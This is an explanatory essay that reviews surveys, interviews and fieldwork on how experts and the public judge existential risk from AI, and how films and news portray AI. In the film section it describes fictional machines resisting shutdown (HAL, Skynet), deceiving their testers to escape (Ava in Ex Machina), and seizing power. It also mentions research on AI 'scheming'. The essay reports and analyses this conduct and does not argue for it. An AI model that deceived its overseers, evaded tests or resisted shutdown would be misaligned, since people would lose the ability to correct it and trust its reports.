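This result counts against the idea that a brief explanation would win over most sceptics. But the reading was meant to take less than five minutes, so the result does not show that knowledge makes no difference. Each passage also had only about 22 readers, so the survey could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point. The test is relevant to the claim about fiction too, because Aschenbrenner's dramatic story of the future did not measurably change experts' minds.

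Field suggests that popular stories may even make experts less worried, because people hear cartoonish versions of the risk, such as *Terminator*, more often than the technical arguments. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". Field did not ask where respondents had learned about AI risk, so the suggestion is still a guess.

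### People who work on existential risk

Two further surveys covered people who already worked on existential risk. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, mostly at research institutes and AI companies. Forty-four (38%) replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%.

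This average varied widely by employer. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a discussion of Bensinger's results, reports a mean of 80% for MIRI staff and 27.8% for everyone else who named an employer. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. People at OpenAI, who worked on the same subject at a company that builds AI, gave a mean of about 21%.

Even Bensinger overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of unsolved technical safety problems permanently ruining much of the future above 10%. On a similar question in his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

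Another team had surveyed a similar group in August 2020 and got much lower figures. Of the 135 people invited, 75 answered, and their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Their question included deliberate misuse, which should if anything have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. But they asked people to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. MIRI staff also made up a smaller share of their respondents. Whether the median for specialists is 10% or 30% therefore depends partly on who replies and how they are asked to answer.

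The most recent such survey covered attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

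The question behind this 25% did not mention AI, so the figure is not a p(doom) for AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and did not assume that a future without human control would be bad.

Asked about spending, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself. The questions were about where the next dollar should go, so some may have thought preventing an AI takeover was important but already better funded than other work.

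Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared the same ideas. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, AI researchers gave a median answer of 10% to a similar question about AI alone. Specialists in existential risk are probably more worried, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

### Forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI experts with two groups that do not build AI, the general public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. They have no special knowledge of AI, but their jobs do not depend on it either.

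In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for AI experts, 2% for the public and 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts and superforecasters had discussed the arguments with other participants before giving final answers, yet the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. This is further evidence against the idea that people disagree only because they haven't heard the arguments.

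If the outsider claim were true, we would expect the opposite order, with outsiders more worried than experts. However, there were only 29 AI experts, all of whom had agreed to join a tournament about existential risk, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions that were settled within a few years, so their track record is less reassuring for a question about 2100.

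The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer comparison, from May and June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70%, AI experts at 62% and the public at 35%. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

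On this question the public was much less worried than the experts. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, though in 2022 they had given far lower estimates of extinction risk. They seem to expect serious accidents, but not ones that would end humanity.

The institute also asked about the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate of this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some of the disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about speed. Two experts who agree on the risk in each case could still differ fivefold in their overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

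### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of another group of outsiders with serious professional experience of risk: 111 specialists in defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and related fields. Most (87%) worked or had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, before the public learned that OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face.

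The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the open letters, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. Among the participants, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical national security officials.

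Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. Their estimates for mass death were much lower. 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The difference may come from what respondents understood by losing control. People could lose control of a single system that escapes onto the internet without losing control of their future. If respondents had in mind a permanent loss of control over powerful systems in general, their answers would be much closer to an estimate of existential risk, even though few expected extinction.

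Two of the survey's headline results need correction. Respondents' median probability that AI would escape human control within ten years was 33%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, misreported this as the share of respondents who expected it to happen. The published range implies that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not.

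The press release also reports that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 of the 56 people, out of 111, who gave usable answers to both questions. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so the risk they saw might have been slightly above or below their limit.

When respondents chose their top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually handing over control to AI systems. Misuse also came ahead of loss of control in the University College London survey of AI researchers.

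### Which answers can be compared

| Date | Groups and numbers | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk (44), surveyed by Bensinger | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intend | Median 30% |
| 2022 | AI experts (29), superforecasters (88), public | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians 3%, 0.38%, 2% |
| Published 2025 | Safety researchers (about 7), academics (about 55), industry (about 14), surveyed by Field | Agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 to 5 | Means 1.57, 3.27, 3.57 |
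| February 2026 | Leaders in existential-risk work (59) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, public | AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians 62%, 70%, 35% |
| April–July 2026 | National security professionals (111) | AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |

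Only groups within the same row can be compared, because they answered the same question. For example, most national security professionals put the probability of human extinction below 1%, so the 33% in their last column doesn't mean they are more worried about extinction than people who work on existential risk (25%).

The rows that allow a comparison give the outsider claim mixed support at best. Field's academics and industry staff were less worried than safety researchers, which fits the claim if safety researchers count as outsiders. Superforecasters and the public are outsiders, but neither group gave extinction a higher probability than AI experts did. None of these surveys sampled the philosophers, physicists and billionaires the claim is usually about.

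### Choosing the job, and closeness to the technology

Selection could explain most of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are worried. If 5% of the worried ones and only 0.25% of the others go into safety work, the safety field will have 100 worried people and 20 unworried ones. It will be 83% worried even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also make the industry less worried, since people who fear advanced AI may refuse jobs building it.

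Researchers can't separate this from the effects of studying the subject if they survey each person only once. They would have to survey the same people before and after those people entered safety work.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who designed, used and criticised the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argued that the people most certain about a technology are those one step removed from it, who use or promote it without having produced the knowledge behind it. The people who produce that knowledge know the technology's weaknesses and are often quite uncertain. Uncertainty is also high among people who distrust the technology or favour a rival to it. The trough is the middle group's low uncertainty on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

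In the missile case, the doubters included supporters of bomber aircraft. Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate, questioned the accuracy of missiles that nobody had rigorously tested. If AI follows the same pattern, the people who develop the most advanced models should be less sure of their control over the models than the managers and customers who rely on their work. Distant critics should also be unsure, so worry among both developers and critics would be unsurprising.

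Whether Field's results fit this pattern depends on who counts as closest to AI. They fit well if safety researchers are closest because they study how control might fail, but look more like the opposite if industry staff are closest because they build the systems. Field's industry group could also include people at different distances from AI, since an engineer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site is further from it than the people who trained the model.

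The national security professionals don't fit the trough well. Many of them advise on technology that others have built, so they should be fairly confident in it, but their median estimate of the probability of losing control was 33%. Perhaps people who distrust AI were more likely to take part. MacKenzie's idea is also about certainty, which is different from worry. An engineer could be very unsure how a model works and still not expect it to harm anyone.

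To compare occupations properly, researchers would have to ask the same question of people who train the largest models, people who adapt those models for customers, people who sell the products, and people who do none of these things. They would record both how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is and how sure they are of that estimate.

### Practising engineers

The evidence on practising machine learning engineers is very weak. Field's industry group has about 14 members, and an unknown number of them were not engineers, because the survey's only category for them was "industry engineer or researcher". With so few people, the average rating of 3.57 has a margin of error of roughly 0.7, so industry staff in general could be neutral about whether people overstate the risks, or could clearly agree that they do.

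The University College London survey had many more respondents from companies, but it missed engineers who do not publish. "Pacing the Frontier" reached such engineers, but only those who chose to sign it.

Researchers can survey technology workers without finding them through published papers. *Recruitment Plan*, a document for a RAND study of attitudes to the use of AI in national security, set a target of 500 completed surveys from full-time Google employees, along with groups from other employers and professions. It proposed recruiting people through targeted advertising on sites such as LinkedIn. The study was about ethics, not extinction, but the same method could reach machine learning engineers by job title.

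## Interviews and fieldwork among researchers

Finding out how researchers became worried about AI takes long conversations with them, or time spent in the places where they talk to one another. Surveys can count the worried researchers but rarely show how they came to worry. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began this kind of work in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton, as large sums of money were reaching people who describe their work as AI safety.

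### How the AI safety field grew

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt in late 2022, but other donors kept the field going.

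Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates AI on web forums. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. They write that real careers often look much like this. These insiders were already worried when they entered the industry. Ahmed also noticed that many people who had been sceptical and on the fringes of the community suddenly became concerned when ChatGPT came out, apparently because of what the program could do.

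Most of the people the team came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and a few had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to read the same books, which Ahmed calls a canon: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's work on effective altruism. All are nonfiction by philosophers who have worked at Oxford. This gives some support to the claim about outsiders, since much of the argument reached these engineers from philosophers, but very little to the claim about fiction.

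Careers advice also brought people into the field. The website 80,000 Hours rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and for years it told readers that hardly anyone was working on existential risk from AI. It also listed suitable jobs, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed thinks the field now has too much money to be called neglected. She also cites Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher who argues that effective altruism attracts people with causes such as animal welfare and then introduces them to more contentious ideas about AI. Ahmed does not know how many recruits notice the difference between those causes and the ideas about AI.

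She mainly criticizes the field's standards of evidence. People post research on forums without peer review and build on one another's posts very quickly, because they think time is short. She argues that the term "AI safety" is so loose that it is hard to point to anything that has made a system measurably safer. She would also like interviewers to ask leading figures what the world stands to lose if they are wrong. When she was interviewed in 2024, some of them expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years, with the earliest deadline in 2027. She wondered what excuse they would give if neither arrived.

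Ahmed called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt, and she wants policymakers to consult people who study the social effects of AI at least as readily as technical experts. But she also described most of the people she had interviewed as "very earnest", which is more persuasive coming from a critic. Not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. She remembers acquaintances who wore the movement's merchandise but said they only liked the community, so it is hard to say who belongs to the movement.

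One of the prizes fits poorly with the picture of a closed group. In September 2022, two months before it collapsed, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk in either direction. People who wanted only agreement would be unlikely to do that, although the fund both chose the questions and paid for the answers.

Ahmed has since turned her attention to the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that about a fifth of the names on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field, and that donors pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska thinks such lists distort what experts believe. Whether a fifth is too many depends on which survey it is compared with. It is far more than the share of researchers who named existential risk as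 their main worry in the University College London (UCL) survey, but well below the share who gave it at least a 10% chance in the latest AI Impacts survey.

### How people in the field reply

When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community meets, the first commenter said the introduction was hard to read and did not seem to have a main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a more substantial reply. It largely accepts Ahmed and colleagues' account of a small, influential group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks thinking alike, but criticizes them for not proposing any minimum standards for research. It proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check their claims.

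Others defend the speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the technology has advanced. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Skipping peer review is therefore less unusual than it would be in medicine.

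Some of the harshest criticism of AI safety research comes from people close to the field. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, listed the reasons colleagues outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with the ape language experiments of the 1970s. The scientists who ran those experiments saw more in the animals' signs than was there. Its authors take the risk from AI seriously, but worry that a tight-knit group who expect dangerous behaviour will be too quick to find it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of the research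 the paper criticises.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews by a member of the field with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert to answer from their own view of the world, without deferring to other people. Common answers to a question about the community's mistakes included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument, so insiders make some of Ahmed's complaints too. These complaints are reasons to check the field's findings carefully, but an argument can be correct even if it was badly reviewed.

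### What 97 researchers said about the arguments

Most of the people Ahmed studied had already accepted that advanced AI is dangerous. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers to learn how ordinary members of the field would respond to the main arguments for this view. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only at universities and 22% only in industry. Only two described their work as long-term AI safety.

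In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes interviews that lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked whether people would ever build AI capable of doing all current human jobs, and 73 of the 97 interviewees said at some point that they would. Gates then asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive instructed to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and put two arguments to them.

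| Argument | Answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Common objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 | Normal development will solve the problem; testing will catch it; people have badly aligned goals too |
| Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 | Designers will not choose goals that produce this incentive; people or other AIs will supervise the system |

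The numbers in each row add up to more than the number who answered because some people accepted an argument at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another. For the first argument, 55 + 58 − 95 = 18, so at least 18 people did both and at most 37 accepted it throughout. The share of these researchers who "accept" the argument is therefore 58% if those who wavered are included and at most 39% if they are not. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each person, so it would not have shown that anyone wavered.

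The objections are mostly about engineering and resemble those of Yann LeCun and Arthur Samuel. The researchers who raised them expected designers to notice and correct faults in time. Seventeen interviewees brought up human misuse of AI as the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large risks were more dangerous.

Most of the interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, 30 had never heard of alignment. Membership in the community Ahmed describes cannot easily explain why those 30 agreed, since they did not know the name of its main research problem. But they may have encountered the idea elsewhere, or found it convincing only because a well-informed person explained it to them.

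Those who accepted the arguments also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many frequently cited papers a researcher has written. This is evidence against the idea that only marginal researchers take the arguments seriously. Academics were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both arguments, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Comparisons between specialities are less reliable. When the analysts sorted interviewees by how they described their own work, 55% of those in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, did not accept the first argument at any point. When they used the interests listed on people's websites and Google Scholar pages instead, the figure was 35%. One person did most of the labelling of the transcripts and could see whose answers they were. Gates also did not ask everyone every question. To avoid annoying people who had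 rejected the arguments, for example, Gates tended not to ask them about working on alignment.

The interviews also changed some of the interviewees' opinions. When Gates contacted them again five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% had done something new at work as a result. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates writes that seeming friendly, knowing the arguments and having academic status probably helped. A hostile interviewer with the same questions might well have recorded less agreement. The lasting effect suggests that a long conversation can do more than the short passages that Field tested, none of which had a significant effect. However, the interviewees' changes were self-reported, and there was no control group.

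In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine learning researchers introductions to AI safety and asked how much they liked and agreed with each. Field attributes the results to the 97 interviews, but the pilot was a separate study. The researchers preferred texts written for machine learning researchers, usually by other machine learning researchers, and they preferred technical texts to philosophical ones. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were probably the most direct about existential risk, were unpopular. The books in Ahmed's canon and the forum posts are mostly of the kind these researchers liked least, which may be one reason 59% of Gates's interviewees had not heard of alignment.

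The hosts of Overthink discussed a report for the US State Department based on interviews with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The interviewees raised many concerns about safety. Unless they were chosen at random, we cannot infer from the interviews what share of employees at these companies are concerned.

### Novels on researchers' shelves

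The common claim that science fiction inspires AI research usually rests on a few anecdotes. To get better evidence, Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers about their reading. In *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), they report that fiction had influenced some interviewees' choice of career and how they thought about their work, and that some used stories to explain AI to the public.

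This supports the view that stories matter to the people who build AI, but not the narrower claim that stories made them afraid. A child who decides to build robots after reading Isaac Asimov has been influenced by fiction but may grow up to be an optimist. If novels shape researchers' expectations, they presumably shape the sceptics' expectations too. People also simplify their memories when asked how their careers began, and may mention a favourite novel rather than a good maths teacher or a job opening because it makes a better story.

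Interviews like these can show that a pattern exists and what it looks like in one person's life, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Suppose an interviewer talks to 20 researchers chosen at random, and five say that a novel brought them into the field. The true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the interviewer found the 20 through friends, or if people who love novels were more likely to agree to an interview about reading, the true share could fall outside even that range.

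*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is corrupt or limited, a new one is about to replace it, and the faithful will enter the new world in better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies are machines into which human minds are copied. Geraci treats science fiction as one of the ways this pattern reached these writers, and does not think they took it straight from scripture.

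Geraci mostly describes hope. Moravec was content for machines to inherit the future, and Kurzweil looks forward to merging with them. Hugo de Garis, who feared a war over whether to build godlike machines, is closer to the worriers. Geraci also visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, and found that such visions had little to do with most people's daily research. He thought the visions were useful mainly in popular books, where they could win the field prestige and funding.

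The AI safety field has also drawn comparisons with religion. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard it with the suspicion they would feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Any prediction of sudden and total change, even a correct one, will sound somewhat apocalyptic, so the resemblance is weak evidence about where the prediction came from.

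### A Harry Potter novel as a way in

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is the best-documented case of fiction bringing people to the subject. He published it free online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In his version, a scientist has raised Harry, who investigates magic by forming and testing hypotheses. Yudkowsky wrote the book partly to teach the style of reasoning from his LessWrong essays, and he directed readers to the site.

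In the forum's own user surveys from the early 2010s, between a fifth and a quarter of respondents said they had found the site through the novel. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including the novel, with influencing their decision to join the field, but gives no number. Some people in the community have used the novel to recruit. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker connected to effective altruism, recommended spending $28,000 on copies for winners of mathematics olympiads.

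The novel has almost nothing about AI. Its clearest reference is a magic mirror whose inscription, read backwards, mentions "coherent extrapolated volition", one of the safety terms in Field's survey. Readers who liked the way Harry thought went on to the forum, where they found the arguments about AI. This is not quite the influence critics have in mind when they blame *Terminator*. Yudkowsky had also warned readers in a 2007 essay not to treat stories as evidence, using *Terminator* as one of his examples.

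Not everyone who arrived adopted his fears. In the 2011 and 2012 surveys, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than hostile AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill most of humanity this century. The respondents were users of a website who chose to answer, and few of them worked on AI. The surveys also can't show how many would have found the forum without the novel. A quarter is therefore a fair estimate of the share of respondents who came through the novel, but not of the share of AI safety researchers who did.

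### HAL and Skynet as things not to fear

Researchers who bring up fictional machines sometimes do so to dismiss them. One respondent to the UCL survey wrote that they worried about how people use AI, not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the military computer in *Terminator*. Another complained of people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". O'Donovan and colleagues print the first comment under malicious use and the second under hype. Their example of an answer about existential risk, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", mentions no film.

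The team picked these individual answers from 3,718 to illustrate its categories. It did not count references to fiction, so the paper doesn't show how many respondents mentioned Skynet, or whether sceptics did so more often than worried researchers. Anyone with the full set of answers could easily count them, and that would be a better test than another round of interviews.

People who worry about existential risk also use the films as a contrast. Yudkowsky's institute contrasted its argument with the robot rebellions of science fiction, much as the UCL respondent contrasted misuse with HAL. A sceptic who rejects Skynet may therefore be rejecting something that most safety researchers do not believe either. But the films may also have put the sceptic off the technical argument, as Field suspects. Gates's interviews suggest this is worth testing, because many researchers who had never heard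 of alignment accepted the argument when someone explained it without referring to the films.

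## What films and news reports show

Sceptics and safety researchers both cite HAL and Skynet as examples of what they do not fear. Whether they are right to set the films aside depends on why the machines attack people, and the reasons are quite different in four of the best-known films.

### Four machines and their motives

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. He reports a fault that two of the astronauts can't find, and they talk in private about disconnecting him. HAL reads their lips. He kills one of them outside the ship, turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the fifth back in, saying the mission is too important to put at risk. The film barely explains why he went wrong. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL was built to report the truth but had orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and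 he acts without any ill will towards them.

Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is an American defence computer that controls the country's weapons. It decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war. Its robots hunt the survivors, and it sends one robot back in time to kill the mother of the resistance's future leader. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet attacked when its frightened operators tried to switch it off.

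The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have already won a war in which people blocked out the sun to cut off their power. They now grow people for energy and keep them quiet in a simulation of ordinary life. Most of the machines seem indifferent to their captives, but Agent Smith, the program who hunts the heroes, tells one of them that human beings are a disease and that he can't stand their smell.

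The disaster in *Ex Machina* (2014) is much smaller. Nathan, the head of a search engine company, invites one of his programmers, Caleb, to his remote house to test a robot called Ava. Nathan plans to erase her memories and reuse her body for a newer model. Ava pretends to be in love with Caleb, who unlocks the doors for her. Nathan explains that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She then kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

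### Malice and badly specified goals

In Norbert Wiener's and Nick Bostrom's argument, the harm is a side effect of a capable machine pursuing the goal people gave it, and the machine resists being switched off only so that it can achieve that goal. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dismisses the argument as a distraction from the power of technology companies, but he fairly summarizes it as an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then "lethal misalignment", none of which requires a machine that hates anyone.

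Of the four machines, HAL comes closest to this. His makers gave him conflicting instructions, he kills to protect his mission, and in the novel he does so without anger. Skynet fits only partly. Its fear of being switched off matches the argument, and one could read its attack as the result of a defence goal that defined "threat" too broadly. But it keeps waging war on humanity long after the danger to itself has passed. The machines in *The Matrix* want a resource, as Bostrom's might, but the film gives them a history of war with people and a villain who loathes humans.

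Ava, in *Ex Machina*, wants freedom, which makes her closer to the robots of *R.U.R.* than to the paperclip machine. Her method is more relevant than her motive, because she behaves as her examiners hope until she no longer needs them. Bostrom distrusted tests of a system that is still weak because it might do the same.

Some popular films come closer than any of these four. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager who thinks he has found a games company's computer starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer belongs to the US military and doesn't distinguish the game from a real war, so it tries to find the missile launch codes. It has no hostile motive and is only trying to win, which makes it very nearly the war machine that Wiener described in 1960. In *WALL-E* (2008), a spaceship's autopilot keeps humanity from returning to Earth because it is still obeying a centuries-old order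 that no longer applies. The central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004) seizes power because it concludes that it can't keep people safe while they are free. Isaac Asimov's original stories often turn on rules that sound right but produce behaviour nobody wanted, though most people remember the rules better than the failures. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the rules "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

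The machines in films are not always malicious, but people nearly always have a chance of beating them. HAL can control every system on the ship, yet one man gets back in and disconnects it by hand. Skynet sends a single robot after a single woman. Safety researchers who expect machines to become far better than people at planning think there would be no such contest. Experts who worry less also find the machines' methods in these films absurd. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who accepted that AI might do a lot of harm but said the way it happens "will not be anything like what's in these movies".

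### Four hopes, each with its own fear

A few famous films can't show what stories about AI are like in general. In 2019 Dihal and Stephen Cave, a philosopher and then her colleague at Cambridge, published a classification based on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
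|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

On this account, loss of control turns a hope into a fear. Dihal has explained in a lecture that the two are paired because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those same qualities would leave it free to refuse. Wiener said much the same about slaves expected to be both intelligent and subservient.

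Only the last fear, "uprising", is plainly about existential risk, although people who had become redundant might also no longer decide anything. "Uprising" describes a machine that turns on its owners, but the machine in the risk argument is still doing what they asked, and none of the eight labels quite fits it. *WarGames* would presumably go under "uprising" with *The Terminator*, which would hide the difference that matters most here.

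The classification also describes kinds of story without measuring how common each kind is. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) has the same limitation. The researchers classified 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers, but they chose the systems partly for their diversity, so the proportion of hostile machines in their sample could not be used to estimate the proportion in science fiction.

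### Who builds AI in the films

Cave, Dihal and two colleagues later studied film in *Who Makes AI?*, starting with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had made a lot of money or won prizes. AI appeared in 142 of them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned at least one person or company that had made it, which gave the researchers 116 makers to examine.

A study of the gender of AI makers in film found that 107 of the 116 makers (92%) were male and nine (8%) were female, including an alien and an emoji. The first woman did not appear until 1997, in an *Austin Powers* comedy. The team put the share of men among real AI professionals at 78%, so films exaggerate an imbalance that is already large. They classed 38 makers as geniuses, 37 of them male.

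If a third of the makers are geniuses, and many of them work alone like Nathan, a disaster in these films will often come from one man's character. In 19 of the films, a man makes a humanlike AI for personal reasons, such as replacing someone he has lost or creating an ideal lover. *Transcendence*, which Stephen Hawking and his co-authors used to introduce their 2014 warning, is about a scientist whose mind becomes a dictatorial AI after his wife uploads it. "Pacing the Frontier" describes a much less dramatic process, in which large teams at competing companies hand more of their work to the models each month.

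Of the 86 films that show who made the AI, 32 show a company and 10 show the armed forces, rather than a lone inventor. The other 56 AI films (39% of the 142) show no maker. Academics and other specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained of such stories, with evil AI and invisible programmers. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by *2001*. But the interviews record which stories the experts thought influential, and experts, like everyone else, may find the same few films easiest to remember.

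### The news before ChatGPT

Researchers have measured how news reports portray AI much more thoroughly than how films do. The earliest large study, published in 2017, analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles. It was by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical of futurists. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reports that they found a consistently optimistic tone overall, but that concern about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years, as had hopes for AI in healthcare and education.

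British news coverage of AI was fairly friendly to the industry. In 2018, a Reuters Institute team found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, so readers were not hearing about AI mainly from philosophers and physicists.

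### What changed after November 2022

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They then used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

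The share of articles with at least one sentence about danger, crime, weapons or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of this rise occurred because articles mentioned AI a third more often on average, which gave each one more chances to include such a sentence. The proportion of all labels that were about danger is a better measure, and it rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, a real but modest change.

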